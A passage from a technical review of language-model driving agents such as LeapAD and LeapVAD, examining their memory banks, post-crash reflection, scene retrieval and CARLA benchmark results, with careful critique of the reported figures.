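Many objects that count as critical under distance rules are harmless, and the VLM gets another chance at the next decision, so these figures do not mean that the agent misses half of all dangers. However, a cyclist who is hard to make out in one image will often be hard to make out in the next, so repeated attempts help less than they would if misses were independent. Overall precision and recall also count a missed parked car the same as a missed pedestrian. Still, the figures show that a language model working only from these descriptions often reasons about an incomplete scene. DiLu did not have this problem because the simulator supplied exact positions.

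### From description to memory bank

GPT-4 receives the description together with a standing prompt that explains the task, lists the meta-actions, sets out traffic rules and specifies the answer format. Ma and colleagues report that including the traffic rules made driving safer, but give no figures.

Traces of these rules appear in the stored reasoning. In one record, the car does not have to stop immediately because a red light is more than 25 metres away. Another includes a recommended speed of less than 3 metres per second near junctions. Some of the agent's accumulated experience is therefore probably written rules applied to particular scenes. That can still be useful, because a worked case may be easier for a small model to follow than a general rule.

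As GPT-4 drives in the simulator, the software saves the description, reasoning and decision from each step as one record. LeapVAD also saves a compact numerical code for the scene, which the fast process later uses to find similar records. LeapAD's standard memory bank has 9,000 records, and the largest version has 18,000.

Extending the memory bank takes little human work because no person labels the decisions, though people did contribute the traffic rules and the public datasets that trained the VLM. The main check on quality is the result of the drive. Ma and colleagues removed some poor records from routes with low driving scores, and LeapVAD's procedure includes a step for checking and updating the bank after GPT-4 finishes driving.

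A route's score is only a rough guide to the quality of a single decision, because a drive can end well despite poor reasoning. In one of DiLu's published examples, GPT-3.5 wrote that 29.55 metres was larger than its preferred following distance of 30 metres. DiLu saves some decisions from every safe drive without correcting them, so such errors can easily enter its memory.

LeapAD's records have similar problems. In one of the three red-light scenes from the earlier example, the recorded command was to keep speed when the car was 37 metres from the light and practically standing still, at 0.04 metres per second. GPT-4 reasoned that the car would approach the light cautiously, but at that speed it would have needed about 14 minutes to get there. The command did no harm in that scene, but the record is a more doubtful example for a moving car. LeapAD retrieved it while travelling at 6.7 metres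 per second, when keeping speed would mean driving on towards the red light. The small model still gave the command to stop.

### Reflection after an accident

GPT-4's review of an accident, called reflection, works as follows:

1. While the car drives, the software saves the scene description, the small model's reasoning and its decision once a second. It keeps the last ten of these samples and discards older ones.
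2. An accident triggers the review. GPT-4 receives the ten samples and a prompt that lists the kinds of error to look for. In LeapVAD, it also receives information about the accident.
3. GPT-4 searches the samples for the step that led to the accident.
4. It writes new reasoning and a new decision for that step.
5. The software adds the scene, with the corrected reasoning and decision, to the memory bank.

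The agent makes two decisions a second, so the queue contains about half of them and covers ten seconds of driving. This is long enough to include a late reaction to a braking vehicle, but not a mistake that began earlier. Corrections are also a very small part of the memory bank. LeapAD's largest version has about 100 reflection records and 18,000 ordinary ones, so the corrections can influence the agent only if it retrieves them at the right moment.

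Ma and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a low-speed collision. Two samples (about two seconds) before the impact, the car was moving at 3.3 metres per second with another vehicle 6.98 metres ahead in the same lane. The description listed this vehicle as driving in the same direction. The small model's reasoning was that the short distance required attention, but that the car should not slow down unnecessarily, and that braking would be appropriate if the vehicle ahead slowed down. The model chose to keep the car's speed.

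GPT-4 identified the vehicle as the main concern and concluded that the car should have stopped. Ma and colleagues attribute the original decision partly to a failure to identify the important object. The small model's written reasoning suggests a different explanation, since it named the right vehicle and the right condition for braking. The model could not determine whether that condition was met, because a description of a single moment does not show whether a vehicle is slowing down. LeapVAD's speeds and motion trends address this problem more directly than a corrected decision does.

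Stopping could plausibly have prevented the crash, but the agent stored GPT-4's correction without testing it. With a half-second delay and firm braking, a car travelling at 3.3 metres per second needs about 2.5 metres to stop. If the 6.98 metres was the clear gap between the two vehicles, the car had plenty of room. If it was the distance between their centres, the gap was only about 2.5 metres, and the car would barely have stopped in time behind a stationary vehicle.

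Reflection does not correct the VLM, and it is least reliable when the VLM caused the accident. Suppose the VLM leaves out a vehicle that the car then hits. GPT-4 must find the faulty decision using ten descriptions that all omit the vehicle. It may pick a decision that was reasonable given the description, and store an instruction to stop on a road that seems clear. Information about the accident might help LeapVAD's model recognise such cases.

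### Testing corrections before storing them

Later agents kept much of this procedure. In *SARAD* (2026), which combines a language model with reinforcement learning, a collision still triggers the review. The language model then decides again, and the software stores the alternative. The agent in *RESPOND* (2025) also mirrors some corrections from left to right and turns specific failures into general strategies. It stores the revised action with a confidence score of 1, although that score comes from the model's own review of the crash.

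A simulator can provide a better check because it can return to the moment before a crash and rerun it with a different action. *XMind* (Guo, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses this method in Highway-env. For each saved moment, the software tries every available action for one decision interval, then lets simple driving programs continue until four seconds have passed. It repeats the test under four traffic conditions, one unchanged and three in which the surrounding vehicles move differently.

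An action counts as recoverable if at least one of the driving programs avoids a collision in each of the four conditions. It counts as dangerous if no program can avoid a collision in at least half of those conditions. After a crash, the software works backwards to find the last moment when a recoverable action was available. It stores that moment only if another available action was dangerous, so that the record shows a choice that mattered.

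One stored case shows why this is worth doing. The car was closing in on a vehicle ahead. Slowing down led to a collision in every simulated continuation, while moving right offered an escape in all four traffic conditions. A language model reviewing the crash in words could easily have recommended braking, as GPT-4 did in the published examples from DiLu and LeapAD.

The agent in *XMind* can also learn from drives that end without a crash. The software examines the riskiest moment of the drive if the risk was high enough. LeapAD's reflection, by contrast, ignores near misses. This is an important limitation for real cars, which should be able to learn without crashing, but it matters little in a simulator, where crashes do no harm.

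The measured benefit of testing the corrections is small so far. On a crowded five-lane road, the full system completed 75 of 90 drives (83.3%) without a collision, compared with 71 (78.9%) when the language model chose the preferred actions by reflection alone. This difference could easily be due to chance. With no stored experience, the agent succeeded in 60 drives, so even untested reflections may have been useful.

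The test can also overestimate how safe an action is. It counts an action as recoverable if some competent program could have avoided a crash afterward, but the language model might not drive as well as that program. Four seconds may be too short for some consequences to appear.

Guo and colleagues also tested DiLu's method with GPT-6 Astra, a far more capable model than the ones DiLu originally used. The method succeeded in 70% and 73% of drives in two settings but only 47% on the most crowded road, so a stronger language model alone did not make this kind of memory safe.

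### How much the stored experience contributes

DiLu may improve so much with memory because the stored scenes teach the model something about traffic, or simply because they make it more cautious. Jia and Li (2026) tried to separate these effects in *When Does Experience Memory Help Closed-Loop LLM Driving Agents?* They wrote their own version of DiLu's memory and reflection for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and tested it on merging traffic in Highway-env. They built ten memories, each from eight different practice drives, and tested each one on the same 100 drives.

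| What the model received | Collision-free drives out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No memory | 51 |
| DiLu-style memory, best of ten | 67 |
| DiLu-style memory, the other nine | 11 to 37 |
| About 800 tokens of irrelevant text | 80 |
| One sentence advising caution | 98 |

Only one memory in ten did better than no memory, and on average memory reduced the number of collision-free drives by 20 out of 100. Researchers who had built only the best memory would have reported a clear success. Irrelevant text did better than any of the memories, apparently because it made the model slow down earlier. A simple program that always slowed down also avoided collisions in 98 drives.

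However, caution does not explain everything. Jia and Li also counted the drives that were both collision-free and reasonably fast. There were 67 such drives with the best memory, 40 with no memory and 29 with the irrelevant text. Reflection also seems to have mattered when the practice drives were favourable. Using the same practice drives that had produced the best result, another memory of their own design avoided collisions in 70% of 40 drives with reflection, and in 47.5% without it.

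These results come from a weak model in a simple simulator. Llama-3.3-70B, a stronger model, avoided collisions in at least 90% of merging drives with or without memory. LeapAD also differs in two important ways: its small model trains on the memory bank as well as reading examples from it, and the bank has thousands of records. When Jia and Li used 40 practice drives instead of eight, two DiLu-style memories scored 54 and 60. These scores are much more consistent than those from eight drives, but too close to 51 to show a benefit.

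In LeapAD's tests, the agent drove better when it drew the same number of examples from a larger memory bank, which suggests that the content of the examples mattered and not only the length of the prompt. Ma and colleagues did not compare those examples with irrelevant text or a plain instruction to be careful, so it is still unclear how much of the improvement came from caution.

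## The heuristic process: fast decisions from retrieved examples

Before the drive, LeapAD trains its small model, Qwen1.5-1.8B, on GPT-4's records in the memory bank. This changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any input. During the drive, LeapAD also puts records of similar scenes in the model's prompt as few-shot examples, without changing the weights.

### Training on the memory bank

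For each record, the model receives a scene description and learns to reproduce GPT-4's reasoning and decision. Ma and colleagues trained the model on the whole bank five times, which took about six hours. Engineers call this distillation because a small model learns some of a large model's abilities.

Standard fine-tuning raises the probability of each successive word in the recorded answer and counts every word equally. In LeapAD's records, the decision is a single word after a paragraph of reasoning. A model can therefore do well in training by writing paragraphs that resemble GPT-4's, even if some end in the wrong command. Standard fine-tuning also does not penalise a dangerous substitution, such as "keep speed" for "stop", more than a harmless one.

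Retrieval has some practical advantages over training. A new record can influence the next decision as soon as it is added to the bank, whereas another round of training takes hours. Engineers can also check which records the model received before a bad decision, but they cannot easily trace a decision back to particular training examples. The main drawback is that retrieved records make the input longer, so it takes more time to process.

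### Finding similar scenes

The full scene descriptions contain a lot of repeated wording, which makes different scenes look alike to a program that compares texts. LeapAD therefore shortens them before searching:

1. The software reduces the description to a caption with the main facts about each critical object, such as its category, lane and distance.
2. A text-embedding model from OpenAI turns the caption into a vector, a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings tend to get vectors that point in similar directions.
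3. The software compares this vector with the vector of every stored scene.
4. It selects the *k* most similar scenes, usually three. The small model receives their descriptions, reasoning and decisions along with the description of the present scene.

If *D* is the description, *F* the shortening step and *T* the text encoder, the vector is

*e* = *T*(*F*(*D*))

The comparison uses cosine similarity:

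similarity(*q*, *m*) = (*q* · *m*) / (|*q*| × |*m*|)

Here *q* is the vector of the current scene and *m* is the vector of a stored scene. The dot product *q* · *m* multiplies the matching entries and adds up the results, and |*q*| and |*m*| are the lengths of the vectors. Vectors that point in the same direction have a similarity of 1, and vectors at right angles have a similarity of 0.

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but this example uses three. Suppose the present scene has the vector (0.8, 0.6, 0) and the bank contains three scenes. All the vectors have length 1, so the similarity between two scenes is the dot product of their vectors.

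| Stored scene | Vector | Calculation | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 | 0.96 |
| B | (1, 0, 0) | 0.8 × 1 | 0.80 |
| C | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 × 0.6 | 0.36 |

With *k* = 2, the software retrieves A and B. With *k* = 3, it also retrieves C, which has little in common with the current scene.

Two scenes can be highly similar and still call for different actions. In the red-light example, the three retrieved scenes had three different decisions, partly because the car's own speed varied. The car was moving at 3.8 metres per second in the scene that ended in "decelerate" and was almost stationary in the other two, while in the present scene it is moving at 6.7 metres per second. The captions describe the objects around the car, so the similarity score does not reflect the car's own speed.

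If the agent had copied the "keep speed" example, the car would have reached the light, 20.8 metres away, in about three seconds. It could have stopped within that distance by decelerating at only 1.1 metres per second squared, so "decelerate" and "stop" were both reasonable commands.

A simple vote among the three examples would have tied. This is a good reason to pass them to a language model, which can also use the speeds and written reasoning, instead of copying the most common action. The model chose correctly here, but the method depends on a 1.8-billion-parameter model identifying which differences matter.

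### An encoder trained on steering and braking

LeapVAD replaces the text comparison with a scene encoder, a neural network that turns a front-camera image and the car's state, including its speed, into a vector of 256 numbers. Half of the vector represents steering, and the other half acceleration and braking. LeapVAD treats two scenes as similar if drivers steer and brake similarly in them.

They trained the encoder on 63,000 moments of simulated driving from CARLA and on the nuScenes training set, which contains real driving. Two scenes match for steering if their steering values differ by less than 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1. They match for braking if both drivers braked or neither did. Contrastive learning moves the vectors of matching scenes closer together and those of other scenes further apart.

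For each half of the vector, the loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

*L* = −log [ Σ exp(*g* · *m* / τ) / Σ exp(*g* · *n* / τ) ]

where *g* represents the scene in question, the upper sum runs over matching scenes *m*, and the lower sum runs over non-matching scenes *n*. The temperature τ sets how strongly the loss responds to differences in similarity. The total loss adds the steering and braking losses with equal weight.

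With one matching scene and one non-matching scene, the formula reduces to (*g* · *n* − *g* · *m*) / τ. If τ is 0.1 and the scene has a similarity of 0.9 to the matching scene and 0.8 to the non-matching one, the loss is −1. If training lowers the similarity to the non-matching scene to 0.5, the loss falls to −4.

LeapVAD tested the encoder by matching each new scene from nuScenes to the most similar training scene and checking whether the two drivers had acted alike.

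| Method | Same steering | Same braking |
|---|---|---|
| LeapAD's text embedding | 60.4% | 76.6% |
| Scene encoder, image only | 82.7% | 83.6% |
| Scene encoder, image and car's state | 83.2% | 87.5% |

The car's state helps mainly with braking, which makes sense because the need to brake depends on speed. The comparison favours the scene encoder because it learned from nuScenes drivers' steering and braking, while OpenAI's model had no special training for this task. Some agreement also happens by chance. For example, if drivers brake in a fifth of all scenes, two random scenes agree on braking 68% of the time. Even with the full encoder, the top match disagrees on braking one time in eight.

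The improvement in driving was much smaller. On Town05 Short, without reflection, LeapVAD scored 82.6 with text embeddings and 83.8 with the scene encoder. This difference is smaller than the two-to-three-point spread between repeated runs. Route completion rose from 96.7% to 99.4%, so the gain in score seems to come from completing more of the route rather than from fewer infractions. The gain may be small because the fine-tuned model could already handle most scenes, or because one good example among the three was enough.

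The encoder also groups scenes by what drivers did, regardless of why, so braking for a pedestrian and braking for a red light count as a match. The small model might then receive an example with the right command but reasoning about a traffic light that is not there.

### How much the examples improve driving

Ma and colleagues tested LeapAD on Town05 Short, varying the number of examples and the size of the memory bank. They used the fine-tuned model throughout, with records that GPT-4 had collected in the same town. The infraction scores here are multiplied by 100.

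| Examples per decision | Records in the bank | Driving score | Route completion | Infraction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 51.8 | 99.7% | 52.5 |
| 1 | 9,000 | 65.0 | 100% | 65.0 |
| 2 | 9,000 | 71.2 | 94.9% | 73.6 |
| 3 | 90 | 60.7 | 98.3% | 62.3 |
| 3 | 900 | 66.7 | 97.9% | 68.1 |
| 3 | 9,000 | 72.3 | 100% | 72.3 |

This result is better evidence about safety than most driving scores because the agent finished almost every route even without examples. The improvement must therefore come from fewer or less serious infractions. If all the infractions were of the same kind, an increase from 52.5 to 72.3 would mean roughly half as many per route. But the infraction score combines collisions with red-light violations, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from avoiding crashes.

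The first example helped most, and the third made little difference. Each tenfold increase in the bank's size added about six points. A bank of only 90 records produced over 40% of the total gain, perhaps because a few worked cases are enough to prompt the model to follow basic rules such as stopping at red lights.

These conditions favoured retrieval, because some of the stored scenes may have come from the same junctions as the test routes. The score without examples, 51.8, was also unusually low. In another experiment on Town05 Short, also with records from Town05, the agent scored 69.9 without examples and 78.1 with them. The only difference between the experiments that Ma and colleagues mention is that they had removed some poor records from the bank.

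If removing a few records caused the difference, it raised the score without examples by 18 points, almost as much as retrieval had added in the first experiment. That seems a lot for such a small change, and some unreported difference may have contributed. When the agent used records from other towns, examples raised the score from 66.4 to 75.7. Eight or nine points is therefore probably a better estimate of what retrieval adds to a reasonably well-trained model than the 20 points in the table.

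### The speed of the fast path

The small model is five times faster than GPT-4, but it may still be too slow for a real car. If GPT-4 needs more than 2.5 seconds per decision, the small model would miss LeapAD's half-second deadline. DiLu took five to ten seconds per decision with GPT-3.5, and a fifth of that would be one to two seconds.

The factor of five also leaves out the time taken to describe the scene. Qwen-VL-7B, which has about four times as many parameters as the small model, has to write this description before the small model can start. In the red-light example, it described four objects and gave the distance and bounding-box coordinates of each. The small model then wrote about 75 words of reasoning. The description was at least as long and came from a larger model, so it probably took more time than the decision.

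This limits the speed of the whole agent. Suppose the description takes two seconds, GPT-4 takes five and the small model takes one. Replacing GPT-4 with the small model cuts the total from seven seconds to three, so the agent becomes only 2.3 times faster.

LeapAD's search for similar scenes also relies on an OpenAI embedding model, which runs on the company's servers. The fast process therefore needs a network connection for every decision, and in a moving car that connection could fail or add delay. LeapVAD's scene encoder removes this dependence, but the agent still uses a VLM to describe every scene.

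Retrieved examples may also become less useful when the agent decides more often. Jia and Li tested their DiLu-style memory at three rates, with 20 drives in each condition. With one decision every two seconds, memory raised the share of collision-free drives by 40 percentage points. At one decision per second the gain was 16 points, and at three per second memory lowered the share by 30 points. The samples were small and the model was weak, but a benefit measured at one rate may not carry over to another. LeapAD makes two decisions per second, which falls between the rate at which memory still helped and the rate at which it hurt.

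### Scenes unlike anything in memory

LeapAD's search always returns the *k* most similar scenes, however different they are from the present one. If scene C were the only record in the toy memory bank, the search would return it despite a similarity of only 0.36. The small model would then have to detect that the example was of little use.

LeapVAD reports that retrieval got worse when the agent moved from CARLA to DriveArena, a simulator with more realistic images, but kept its memory bank from CARLA. For a junction with broken traffic lights, the search returned scenes with some kind of traffic light or sign, but the matches were noticeably poorer than in CARLA. A scene with working lights may not show the agent how to drive through a junction where the lights are out.

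Poorly matched examples can be worse than none. In another test by Jia and Li, the car followed a vehicle that repeatedly braked hard and sped up again. The agent avoided a collision in 9 of 20 drives without memory and in 19 with a DiLu-style memory, which compared detailed text descriptions. With a memory that compared only the types of object and their relations, it avoided a collision in 2. This coarser comparison probably left out details needed for a good match. Even the DiLu-style memory was unreliable, and its success rate fell to 10% when the stored experience came from a different set of practice drives.

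An agent can instead treat a low similarity as a warning, which LeapAD does not do. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) describes a system that stores vectors from a robot's ordinary experience and compares each new observation with them. If the best match is poor, a language model assesses whether the robot should start one of several prepared safety manoeuvres. With a threshold of 0.5, scene A in the toy example would count as familiar and scene C would not.

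A similarity threshold can still miss unusual dangers. If the VLM leaves a fallen ladder out of its caption, the caption matches that of an empty road, and the scene appears familiar. LeapVAD's encoder works directly on the image, but its training places scenes close together when drivers act alike, so a strange obstacle might end up near many ordinary braking scenes. That could help the agent choose to brake, but it would make the obstacle harder to recognise as new. Finding useful examples and detecting unfamiliar scenes may therefore require separate encoders.

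*RESPOND* uses a stricter definition of a familiar scene. Its agent divides the surroundings into a grid of three lanes and five sections from back to front, and gives each of the 15 cells a risk level from 0 to 3. When a high-risk grid exactly matches a stored one, the agent reuses the stored action. Exact matches can be rare because there are 4¹⁵, or about 1.07 billion, possible grids. Without one, the agent looks for partial patterns, such as danger on the left, which rules out a lane change to that side. If the situation is new, a language model proposes an action, which then goes through a safety check.

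On 53 recorded motorway scenes in which another vehicle cut in dangerously, *RESPOND*'s decisions led to lower risk than the human driver's in 84.9% of cases. The comparison favours *RESPOND* because the scenes were chosen for having turned out to be dangerous, so many alternatives to the driver's action would probably have reduced the risk. The grid is also designed for vehicles and road edges, with no cell for a traffic light.

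An agent that follows general rules doesn't need to find a matching past example. Jia and Li had a language model condense eight practice drives into at most eight rules, and gave the driving model those rules at every decision. With five sets of practice drives, the agent avoided collisions in 97% or 98% of test drives. With five other sets, the figures were 98%, 33%, 3%, 78% and 23%. In the best cases, the agent mostly slowed down. Distilling experience into rules was no more reliable than retrieving it, because the result depended heavily on which experience the agent happened to collect.

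### Retrieval in later driving agents

Newer agents combine retrieval with a VLA that produces a path. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *VLADriver-RAG* that agents should not search for images that look alike, because two pictures of the same junction can differ only in the colour of the traffic light. Their software converts each scene into a graph, with points for vehicles, lanes, signs and lights, and lines for relations such as "is ahead of" or "is driving on". An encoder turns a short sequence of these graphs into a vector, and is trained so that the distance between two vectors matches a separate measure of how much the two sequences differ. The agent retrieves ten scenes from a database of 800,000 for each decision.

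*PersonaDrive* (Srewa, Iddamsetty et al., 2026) is also designed to avoid misleading matches. Its training data include pairs of scenes that look alike but differ in the driver's speed or route instruction. Training pushes the vectors of these scenes apart and gives such pairs extra weight. The agent builds on SimLingo, an existing VLA, and adds the retrieved scenes and the paths their drivers took to its input.

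Both groups tested their agents on Bench2Drive.

| Agent | Retrieved examples | Driving score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLADriver-RAG | None | 85.1 | 66.6% |
| VLADriver-RAG | Ten, by appearance | 86.7 | 67.2% |
| VLADriver-RAG | Ten, by scene graph | 89.1 | 70.4% |
| SimLingo | None | 85.1 | 67.3% |
| SimLingo with further training | None | 85.1 | 66.4% |
| PersonaDrive | One | 81.6 | 62.2% |
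| PersonaDrive | Two | 89.0 | 72.3% |
| PersonaDrive | Four | 89.3 | 73.1% |

The results support retrieval and suggest that the choice of examples matters. Zhao and colleagues gained 1.5 points by matching examples by appearance and 4.0 by matching them by scene graph. About 0.9 of those 4.0 points came from also giving the model the graph of the present scene, which describes the current traffic better but is not a retrieved example. The order in which they trained the parts of the system had a similarly large effect of 2.4 points.

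Srewa and colleagues used a stronger control. They gave SimLingo the same further training without retrieved examples, and its driving score did not change. The drop with a single example is harder to explain. The model had trained with two examples, so one, three and four were all equally unfamiliar, but three and four did no harm. At the least, an agent trained to rely on examples can drive worse than the original model when it receives too few.

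Neither study tests LeapAD's idea that a slow language model should produce the experience. For the Bench2Drive results, PersonaDrive retrieved scenes from a rule-based expert program that had access to the simulator, and SimLingo had already been trained on the same program's driving. Retrieval can evidently help even when a model has already been trained on the material. The database also covered the same types of scenario as the test, though not the same routes, so the results provide little evidence of how well retrieval works in new types of scenario.

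Retrieval also takes time. With two retrieved examples, PersonaDrive took 558 milliseconds per step, compared with 480 for SimLingo. The search accounted for about a quarter of the increase, and much of the rest came from the longer input. Zhao and colleagues found that a larger database improved driving but slowed the search. Bench2Drive's standard procedure does not penalise the delay from retrieval, but in the SWIFT experiment a half-second delay reduced driving performance by far more than retrieval improved it in PersonaDrive.

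All of these agents store information from earlier drives, but they can still lack a record of what happened a few seconds ago in the current one. At an all-way stop, for example, cars leave in the order they arrived, which a single image does not show. Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Autonomous Driving Agent with Language-Based Memory*, trained a VLA to write short notes about important objects, such as "left car arrives at the crossing". Its later input includes these notes, which cover roughly the last ten seconds.

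In an open-loop test at such junctions, the notes reduced the average distance from the human driver's path to 1.87 metres, from 1.95 metres for a model with the same training but no memory. The model with notes set off at about the right time in 45.0% of cases, compared with 43.8% without them. It failed to stop about as often with notes (5.3%) as without (5.2%).

The quality of the model's notes seems to be the main limitation. At an earlier stage of training, the model answered 46% of questions about the scene correctly with its own notes and 90% with accurate reference notes. Yan and colleagues used reinforcement learning to raise accuracy with the model's own notes to 52%, still well below the 90% with reference notes.

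## What LeapAD and LeapVAD achieved in closed-loop tests

In CARLA, LeapAD's small model drove about as well as its teacher, GPT-4, but only after its memory bank included experience from the test town. The table below shows the driving scores of both versions of the agent on Town05 Short. In some runs the analytic process drove the car by itself, which shows how well the teacher drives.

| Version | Model that drives | Experience from Town05 | Driving score |
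|---|---|---|---|
| LeapAD | GPT-4 | None | 81.3 ± 2.4 |
| LeapAD | Small model, 9,000 records | None | 75.7 ± 1.4 |
| LeapAD | Small model, about 18,000 records | Ordinary records and reflections | 83.1 ± 0.3 |
| LeapVAD | GPT-4o | None | 86.6 |
| LeapVAD | Small model, 18,000 records | None | 83.8 |
| LeapVAD | Small model, 18,100 records | Reflections only | 88.2 |

The ± figures give the spread between repeated runs. For LeapVAD the spread was typically two to three points.

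In both versions, the small model's advantage over its teacher is within this spread. LeapAD beat GPT-4 by 1.8 points, while GPT-4's score varied by 2.4. If the ± figures are standard deviations over three runs, LeapAD's lead is about 1.3 times its standard error, a gap that chance often produces. LeapVAD beat GPT-4o by 1.6 points. The small model can apparently match its teacher on these routes, but there is no good evidence that it drives better.

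Without experience from the test town, LeapAD scored 5.6 points below GPT-4, or about 3.5 standard errors on the same assumption. LeapVAD scored 2.8 points below GPT-4o, which is close to its spread. These lower scores are more relevant to a real car, which will often drive on roads it has never practised on.

LeapAD's best run also differed from its weaker one in several ways. Ma and colleagues added ordinary records from Town05 and about 100 reflection records, and doubled the size of the bank. With ordinary records from Town05 alone, the agent scored 78.1. The best run scored five points higher, which could be due to the reflections or the larger bank.

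The comparison is slightly unfair to the teacher, GPT-4, which received the scene description and the traffic rules but no retrieved examples. The small model had both training and examples. GPT-4 might have scored higher with the same examples and corrections in its prompt.

### The case for the small model

Even a tie with GPT-4 would be a useful result, because the small model is about five times faster. The driving score does not reflect this speed if the simulator waits for each decision.

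Ma and colleagues also emphasise how little labelled data their agent needed. They trained the VLM on 11,000 examples. InterFuser, a driving network that combines cameras with LiDAR (laser distance sensors), used about three million and scored 95.0 on Town05 Short. Roach, the best camera-only agent in their comparison, scored 65.3. Even without experience from Town05 or VLM training on images from that town, LeapAD beat Roach by ten points, which is much too large a gap to be chance.

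The saving in labeled data is less impressive in a simulator than it would be on real roads, because CARLA tracks the position of every object and labels are easy to produce there. The count also excludes the enormous amount of text and images used to pretrain GPT-4 and the VLM. Ma and colleagues put LeapVAD's training data at 1/73 of InterFuser's, which would be about 41,000 labeled examples, nearly four times as many as its predecessor, LeapAD, used.

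### The gain from reflection

LeapVAD gives the clearest measurement of reflection's effect, because Ma and colleagues changed nothing else. After four rounds of reflection, the driving score rose by 4.4 points, from 83.8 to 88.2, while route completion rose by only 0.1 percentage points. Almost all of the gain therefore came from fewer or less serious infractions. The gain is larger than the usual spread between runs, so it is probably real, though a few more runs would make this more certain.

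However, the agent collected its reflections in the same town where it was tested, and in LeapAD's experiments on the test routes themselves. When the agent returns to a place where it once crashed, the stored correction describes nearly the same scene, so the search is likely to find it. On an unfamiliar road, the search would find these corrections much less often. Part of the gain may therefore come from knowledge of particular junctions. A fairer test would collect reflections on some routes and score the agent on others.

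The improvement in LeapAD's own reflection experiment may also be partly due to chance. Ma and colleagues selected nine routes on which the agent had scored below 50, ran several rounds of reflection with a bank of 900 records, and found that most of the scores improved. Routes selected for low scores tend to improve on a second attempt even if the agent has learned nothing. Suppose that on one route the agent hits two vehicles in half of its runs, scoring 36, and drives perfectly in the other half. If researchers select the route after a score of 36, its average score in later runs will be 68, a gain of 32 points without any learning. LeapVAD's gain of 4.4 points does not have this problem because it is an average over the whole benchmark.

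The threshold of 50 also excluded many ordinary accidents. Under the first version of CARLA's scoring, an agent that finishes a route scores 60 if it hits one vehicle and exactly 50 if it hits one pedestrian. A route could fall below the threshold only if the agent committed several infractions, committed one and didn't finish, or made very little progress.

In LeapVAD's published example of reflection, the car hit a cyclist in the last stored step. GPT-4o traced the accident to a decision seven seconds earlier, when the car kept its speed but should have slowed down. Slowing down then could well have prevented the collision, but a scene seven seconds before an accident may look ordinary. Storing advice to slow down in such a scene could make the agent more cautious in general, which would also raise the infraction score but reduce progress somewhat.

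### Progress and penalties on Town05 Long

LeapAD completed every route on Town05 Long, but its infraction score was only 51.7 out of 100. If all the infractions were of one type, that score would correspond to a little more than one collision with a vehicle per route, or nearly two red-light violations.

Ma and colleagues compared LeapAD with TCP, a camera-only driving network without a language model. TCP had an infraction score of 73.0 but completed only 80.4% of the distance. A car that stops early has less opportunity to break rules, so part of the difference comes from distance. Assuming that penalties build up at a steady rate, the infraction score for a complete route would be

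adjusted infraction score = (infraction score)^(1 / route completion)

with both scores written as fractions. For TCP this gives 0.73^(1/0.804), or about 0.68. The adjustment closes only about a quarter of the gap, so LeapAD's greater progress does not explain most of its extra penalties.

| Agent | Sensors | Driving score | Route completion | Infraction score | Adjusted to a full route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
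| LeapAD | Cameras | 51.7 | 100% | 51.7 | 52 |
| TCP | Cameras | 57.2 | 80.4% | 73.0 | 68 |
| MILE | Cameras | 61.1 | 97.4% | 63 | 62 |
| TransFuser | Cameras and LiDAR | 31.0 | 47.5% | 77.0 | 58 |
| LeapVAD | Cameras | about 73.7 | about 94.5% | 78.0 | 77 |
| LFP | Cameras and LiDAR | 91.1 | 99.6% | 92 | 92 |

LeapVAD's driving score here is calculated from its reported 42.6% improvement over LeapAD, and its route completion by dividing the driving score by the infraction score.

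The raw infraction score can mislead. TransFuser's 77.0 looks much safer than LeapAD's 51.7, but TransFuser covered less than half of the distance, and the adjusted scores are only six points apart. MILE, another camera-only network, is a simpler comparison because it finished nearly as much of the route as LeapAD. Its infraction score was still 11 points higher than LeapAD's.

LeapAD's infraction score is also lower on Town05 Long than on Town05 Short, where its best was 87.8, but this isn't evidence that it drives worse on Town05 Long, because the routes differ greatly in length. A car that collected penalties at the Short rate would have an infraction score of only about 16 after a kilometre.

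LeapVAD improved on infractions, with an adjusted infraction score of 77, far above LeapAD's and also above TCP's. Ma and colleagues report that it drives more cautiously and sometimes runs out of time, which lowers its route completion. Slightly lower route completion in return for far fewer penalties is a good trade for safety, although a higher driving score would have obscured it. The results are somewhat uncertain because Town05 Long has only ten routes, so one collision with a vehicle on an otherwise clean route lowers the average infraction score by four points.

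### The missing collision rate

None of these results includes a separate collision rate, so the effect on safety remains partly unknown. LeapAD's best infraction score on Town05 Short, 87.8, could come from very different driving records. If the only infractions were collisions with vehicles, one per affected route, about 31% of the routes would have had a collision. With routes averaging 70 metres, that is more than four collisions per kilometre. If the only infractions were red-light violations, again one per affected route, about 41% of the routes would have had a violation, with no collisions.

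The truth is presumably somewhere in between, since Ma and colleagues give a collision and a red-light violation as the two typical failures. The same uncertainty applies to the gain from reflection. An agent that learned from its accidents to stop at lights would improve its infraction score but would not necessarily have fewer collisions, at least in a simulator where running a red light often does no harm.

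### Older baselines and a mapped route

Most of the agents in LeapAD's comparison were at least a year old. The comparison leaves out VADv2, a planner without a language model that Chen, Jiang and colleagues described in *VADv2* (2024), three months before the LeapAD paper appeared. VADv2 rates 4,096 possible paths taken from recorded driving and selects a likely one. The later conference version of *VADv2* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate training penalty for paths that conflict with the road boundary or with the movements of other vehicles.

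VADv2 achieved a driving score of 85.1 on Town05's long routes using only cameras, according to Paper Notes' summary, *VADv2*. LeapAD scored 51.7 on these routes and LeapVAD about 73.7. VADv2 had no advantage from practice in the test town, since its project page lists five training towns that don't include Town05. *LFP* (2024), which combines cameras with LiDAR, scored 91.1. LeapVAD is thus well behind the best agents of its time on this test, and the description "better than all camera-only methods" applies only to the agents in its own comparison.

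Scores copied from one paper to another can also be unreliable. Ma and colleagues give Roach a route completion of 80.4% and an infraction score of 54.4 on Town05 Long, while Chen and colleagues and *LFP* give 96.4% and 43. The driving scores are nearly the same (43.6 and 41.6), but by the first set of figures, Roach is a fairly safe agent that gets stuck, and by the second, it is a riskier agent that nearly always finishes the route.

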